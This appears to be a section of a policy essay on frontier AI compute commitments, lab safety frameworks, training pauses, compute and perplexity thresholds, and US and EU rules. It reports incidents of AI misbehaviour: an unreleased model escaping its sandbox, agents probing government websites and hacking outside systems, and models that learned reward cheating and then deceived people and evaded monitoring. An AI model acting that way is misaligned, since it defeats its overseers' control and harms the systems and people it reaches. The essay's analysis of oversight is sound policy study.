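OpenAI has been bolder in public. In August 2025 Altman said the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). Quantum Zeitgeist reports that OpenAI later added three gigawatts of capacity within 90 days. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year, so three would cost $30–45 billion a year. Brockman expected OpenAI's whole computing bill for 2026 to be about $50 billion, so the three gigawatts probably include sites that were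 not yet running.

OpenAI's best argument for committing years ahead is that it keeps running short of compute. It was short of chips when it released GPT-4 and again with GPT-4.5. In September 2026 Brockman described the company as "so compute bottlenecked" that it had cancelled Sora, its video generator, to concentrate on other products. A lab that buys too little compute loses customers and has to drop projects, and it can't quickly add more because the next data centre is a year or two away. Reasoning models increase the need because they use more compute for each answer. Brockman also sees the billion people who use ChatGPT as an investment that will pay off as the models do more for them.

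A shortage is good evidence that people want the product at its current price, which is zero for many ChatGPT users. It is weaker evidence that they will pay enough to cover contracts signed for 2028. Amodei had the same problem with his revenue curve, although paying customers are a better guide to future revenue than free users.

The two companies agree that AI will need far more compute, as OpenAI's founders believed in 2017. Amodei expected the industry to build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and to triple that each year, which would reach about 300 gigawatts and cost several trillion dollars a year by 2029. The companies disagree about how much of that a single company should commit to paying for in advance.

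### Who decides now

The public accounts of GPT-4.5 and Astra describe the engineers' choices in some detail but leave out who signed for the computing capacity. The person who signed for GPT-3's is also unnamed, but was probably one of three executives. By 2026 more people had a say, mostly in how much compute a lab could have and only rarely in what it trained.

Cloud companies have lost some of their power over OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says that the model was trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider. Oracle is now a supplier too, so OpenAI no longer depends on one partner's approval. It depends more on Nvidia. Although OpenAI has designed its own chip, Brockman told Stratechery, "We need Nvidia, there's no question about it." He also agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that early problems with Nvidia's hardware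 had delayed very large models.

Investors and lenders decide how much more a lab can spend than it earns. Amodei gave a simplified example. A lab spends $1 billion to train a model, which then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the same year the lab spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $8 billion, which investors or lenders have to cover. He said a lab with no revenue could not raise money or buy more compute for the next year. A good scaling curve may also help persuade investors, who have less reason to ask what a particular model might be able to do.

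Executives can still hold back a run after their company has paid for the chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before Astra, announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold for safety reasons. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

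In Amodei's account, a lab chooses its total compute, and demand then determines how it is divided between customers and research: "It doesn't get determined by you." Suppose a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers, expecting $150 billion in revenue. If demand is higher than expected, serving it takes chips from research, so the lab makes more money but trains less. If demand is lower, the lab loses money and has more chips for training than it planned. A company with disappointing sales could then have the spare capacity for a giant run and a strong reason to hope that the next model sells better.

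## 2023–2026: Safety conditions before and during training

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, OpenAI and Google did not have to meet any safety condition before they started GPT-3, PaLM or GPT-4. Companies began to write such conditions down in September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out, and the American and European governments added rules of their own. A condition can apply at five points:

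1. when a company buys or reserves compute, often a year or two before it knows what it will train
2. when it starts a run
3. at checkpoints, where engineers can test a saved copy of the unfinished model
4. when employees begin to use the finished model inside the company
5. when the company releases the model to the public

A pre-training gate is a condition that a lab must meet before it starts a training run or continues it past a set checkpoint. Most rules written since 2023 apply only at release, when the lab has already paid to train the model and its staff may have used it for months.

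### Promises to test and to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models reached a level before the required safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

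In Anthropic's first years, some people thought it was promising more than this. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment, and because the commitment concerned releases, it would not have kept the company from training a model that advanced the frontier.

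A lab can pause training before a model becomes dangerous only if it tests the model often enough. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better methods as extra compute, so a run that is twice as efficient counts double. OpenAI planned to test at every twofold increase in its first Preparedness Framework (December 2023), and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in its first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024).

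If OpenAI had last tested GPT-3, which used about 1/65 of GPT-4's compute, and had not improved its methods since, these intervals would have required tests at the following points in the GPT-4 run.

| Interval | Share of GPT-4's compute used at each test |
|---|---|
| Every doubling | 3%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 49% and 98% |
| Every fourfold increase | 6%, 25% and 98% |
| Every sixfold increase | 9% and 55% |

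With the fourfold interval, OpenAI would have tested GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training and then not again until it was almost finished. Anthropic tried to allow for such gaps with a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to flag a model that would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. That was ambitious, because the best published method for predicting when a model will first manage a known task has worked only for models trained with two to four times as much compute. A partly trained model also tends to score worse than its compute would suggest, because its learning rate is still high.

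### Who could stop a run, and for what

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has crossed a threshold. Sam McCandlish was the first to hold that office, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him. Both had forecast that a giant GPT-3 would keep improving. They understood the forecasts as well as anyone, but they were also co-founders of the company whose runs they might have to stop.

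Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy affected its safeguards more than its training. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It did not have to pause because the protections were ready.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026. TIME reported that the company now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under these conditions, Anthropic has no duty to delay a model it considers dangerous if it believes another lab is ahead. Kaplan told the magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training on its own. The company instead promised more openness, including regular reports on the risks of its models.

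OpenAI's first framework graded risks from low to critical, and the company would not further develop a model that still posed a critical risk with safeguards in place. In the second version, of April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached a "Critical" ability until the company had worked out what safeguards such a model would need. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. For AI that improves AI, one test is whether a model can produce a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for months.

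Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model triggered an early warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as more precise tests. Internal councils approve the response. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. This was useful because a lab can run such a model on its own research for months without releasing it.

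Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years and was always conditional. The 2023 version made an exception for emergencies involving reckless rivals. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's rule for Critical abilities survived the first revision of its framework, but the framework also has an exception for competition. All three frameworks leave the decision to people inside the company.

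### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training in response to an incident rather than a scheduled test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers test it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that the company cited both security and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. The title of OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, includes "critical", the framework's word for its top level.

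In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had halted training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost".

These pauses are the best evidence that a company will interrupt expensive runs for safety. They also set OpenAI back less than abandoning a run would have, since it could resume from saved copies, and it still presented GPT-6 Astra two weeks after the August pause. Both pauses came after a model had done something alarming. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a New York Times report which found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's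 models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, somebody at OpenAI foresaw the danger but was unable to stop the work.

### Laws that count compute

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments assumed more pre-training was the way to make AI more capable. Compute is also a practical measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts.

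| Rule | Which models | What the developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | over 10²⁶ operations | report planned and current training, and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce risks | in force |
| California's SB 53 | over 10²⁶ operations | publish a safety framework and a report at release | in force since January 2026 |
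| New York's RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ operations | much the same, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | starts in January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | "covered frontier models" | may give the government early access | voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | superintelligent AI and listed "precursor" traits | stop | proposed in September 2026 |

The 2023 order was the only one of these rules to cover hardware. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report it to the government, but did not need permission to build it or start a training run. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second, roughly the size of the system on which OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra.

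Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. A lab that has planned a run well will usually know before training begins, so this is the closest thing to a pre-training rule in force, though it requires only notification. The remaining duties, such as testing the model, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents, apply to companies that offer it in the EU. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order them to withdraw a model from the market. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, mainly postponed duties for a separate category, high-risk AI systems.

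The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter in one respect. Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to continue developing a model only if they judged its risks acceptable. The companies define acceptable risk themselves, in frameworks like the ones described above.

California also relies on the companies' own frameworks. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow one, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. It must also send summaries to the state of the risks from internal use of its models. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

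New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred companies from deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's. A White House proposal to override state rules on AI could make both laws irrelevant if Congress adopts it. As of July, the proposal had not become law, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a machine-generated summary.

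### Federal reviews before release

In 2026 the US government began to examine models more closely, though only late in their development. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the models can do, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

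On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access when they schedule releases. Officials finished the framework on time, by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House called them in for a briefing.

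A voluntary review can still pressure a company that needs the government's goodwill. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule officials whenever they try to restrict a model.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary commitments. The text, one page long, sets out four layers of checks, among them evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight by a board. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only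 "a start". The reported terms concern auditing, oversight and security, so each company still decides when to start a run.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, would go much further. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A ban on precursor traits makes the forecasting problem severe, because a lab often cannot tell before a run whether the model will have a given trait. Congress could solve this by banning all runs above some size, but that would mean relying on a compute threshold again.

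### Past runs under the new thresholds

The thresholds would have missed most of the runs that established scaling.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1/32 | 1/320 |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1/20 | 1/200 |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/4 | 1/40 |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 1/5 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 times | 1/2 |
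| GPT-6 Astra (rough calculation) | 8 × 10²⁶ | 80 times | 8 times |

Governments first set these thresholds in 2023 and 2024 for future models, so GPT-3 falling below them is not a flaw. But the comparison shows what kind of model each threshold selects. The EU's would have covered GPT-4 and also Behemoth, which disappointed Meta. It would not have covered Chinchilla, which beat much larger models even though DeepMind trained it with about one seventeenth of the threshold compute.

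A 10²⁶ FLOP threshold may already miss important models. In December 2026 McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. California counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold, which may bring some of these models over it. But as methods improve, labs can train more capable models with less compute, and a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models its drafters had in mind.

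If the law had required an independent reviewer to approve GPT-3 in early 2020, OpenAI could have shown the scaling-law curve and explained that larger versions of GPT-2 did better on many tasks. Nothing available then suggested that GPT-3 would be able to add three-digit numbers or write Python programs. The risk that its news articles would pass for real ones was easier to predict. If OpenAI had first trained the seven smaller versions and tested their articles on readers, the reviewer would have seen that people did little better than chance at telling the largest version's articles from real ones.

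For PaLM, two years later, a reviewer could also have studied GPT-3 and Gopher, but the results on many individual tasks would still have surprised them. OPT and BLOOM copied GPT-3's size, so a reviewer could have used GPT-3 as the forecast and examined almost everything that mattered in advance. GPT-4 was harder to assess beforehand. OpenAI could forecast its loss and many of its results on coding problems, but Bill Gates had not expected a model to pass the biology exam so soon.

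A reviewer would therefore have had the most evidence about replications, where surprises were least likely, and the least about the runs that went furthest beyond earlier models. Refusing every run with an uncertain outcome would have stopped GPT-3 and GPT-4, although neither caused a known catastrophe, while approving every run without specific evidence of danger would have allowed all of them.

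### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure to replace compute. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the company's loss for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as for an unreleased one, and suggested that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

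Under the proposal, labs would not train past a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone, and further limits would follow. Altman and Brockman explained why in an OpenAI essay dated 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Perplexity is well suited to being a pre-training gate because loss is the only result that labs have learned to predict accurately long before a run ends. Engineers could usually tell before training started whether a model would cross the limit. A perplexity limit also accounts for more efficient training methods. If a lab needs only half the usual compute to reach a given loss, the limit still applies at the same loss, whereas a compute threshold would let that lab train a model that others would need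 twice as much compute to match. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

But a lab can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, responded to OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI knows the loss at which its models began to solve open problems only because it has already trained them. To choose the next limit, someone would have to guess what models past it could do.

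### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He had led the 2020 study that showed how to predict loss. He called loss "an excellent research tool", but his main objection was that pre-training loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures.

Anthropic rates models with an internal index of overall ability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models. The perplexities can be calculated from the losses.

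| Model | Pre-training loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 2.5 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 2.5 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 2.5 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 137 |

The first three losses lie between 0.902 and 0.904. If labs had agreed never to go below 0.90, OpenAI could have trained o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years and affected OpenAI mainly from GPT-5.3 onwards, when the loss began to fall again.

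Kaplan also warned that labs held back in pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model can learn to earn its rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. Anthropic was also concerned that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and then move quickly once the limit rose (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

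Comparing labs is also difficult, because each measures loss on its own private code, and token size alone can change the figure. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, but one reads it in tokens that are 10% longer. It makes fewer predictions, each covering more text, so its loss per token is 10% higher. Under the 2020 scaling law for compute, a 10% difference in loss corresponds to almost seven times the compute (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). A lab could use that much more compute before reaching the limit just by switching to longer tokens. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but labs would also have to agree on a common text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

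A limit on loss alone would therefore control pre-training well but would control the abilities people fear much less well. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including a model's ability after all training and its tendency to evade monitoring. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed to report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk teams'. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. An agreement would need them, because a company under commercial pressure would otherwise be measuring its own models on text that nobody else can see.

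### Choosing what the model never reads

A lab can also make a model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. The lab has to decide to do this before training starts, because engineers cannot easily delete what a model has learned from a few documents among billions.

The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal doubled the new model's failure rate on the test but left more than four fifths of its improvement over the previous model.

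Hacking may be hard to prevent by filtering training data. A model that can find and repair faults in ordinary programs has much of what it needs to exploit them, and no lab wants to remove ordinary programs. Biology is more promising because fewer documents contain the dangerous details. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered such documents from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities and still resisted relearning the material after training on 300 million tokens of it, but they could use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

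That resistance matters most for models like Kimi, whose parameters Moonshot published in November. Anyone can remove such a model's refusals by training it further, and Moonshot can't take back the published parameters. To use filtering, a lab has to know which abilities it would rather not teach, but it doesn't have to forecast exactly when they will appear. The method therefore offers little protection against abilities nobody has thought of.

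### Gating early or late

The best reason to set safety conditions early is that stopping becomes less attractive as a run goes on, even to a lab that ignores sunk costs. Suppose a run costs $500 million and the lab expects the model to earn $600 million. Before the run starts, an expected harm of more than $100 million would be reason enough to cancel it. Once 90% of the compute has been used, finishing costs only another $50 million, so the expected harm would have to exceed $550 million to justify stopping. The lab also has less reason to stop because it won't bear all of that harm itself. In practice, being able to use the chips for something else makes stopping somewhat easier, but doesn't reverse the trend.

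Early conditions can also deal with dangers that arise before release. The model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in August 2026 was unreleased, as were three internal models on Anthropic's loss curve. A thief could steal any of them, so a lab that needs better security for a model should have it in place before the model exists.

Critics have a strong objection to approving training runs based on forecasts of a model's abilities, because a lab knows least at the start. Once it has used 90% of the compute, it can test a nearly finished model instead. But a review before training could cover the lab's preparations without any forecast. Before GPT-3's training began, a reviewer could have checked whether OpenAI had adequate security, tests ready for the checkpoints, a list of results that would stop the run, and a named person with the authority to stop it. Such a review could turn into paperwork,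 especially if the reviewer works for the people who want the run. The reported warnings at OpenAI suggest that the reviewer's independence matters more than the length of the checklist.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, as Chinchilla and the recent Claude models illustrate, but it works better for choosing which developers must answer questions. Regulators would have to lower the compute threshold from time to time as methods improve, which would bring in more companies with harmless models. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests limiting the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable, instead of the size of any one run. That limit would cover reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pre-training. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress,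 partly because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel what they do.

Competition has changed company policy more than any other objection. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI wrote it into its framework. Altman told employees in September 2026 that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement could be difficult. OpenAI paused twice without an agreement and remained among the leaders, which weakens the objection a little, but both pauses were short. A lab that expected to wait a year for better monitoring would have to trust its rivals to wait too, and Moonshot, whose best model is only months behind, is not among the six companies that signed the accord.
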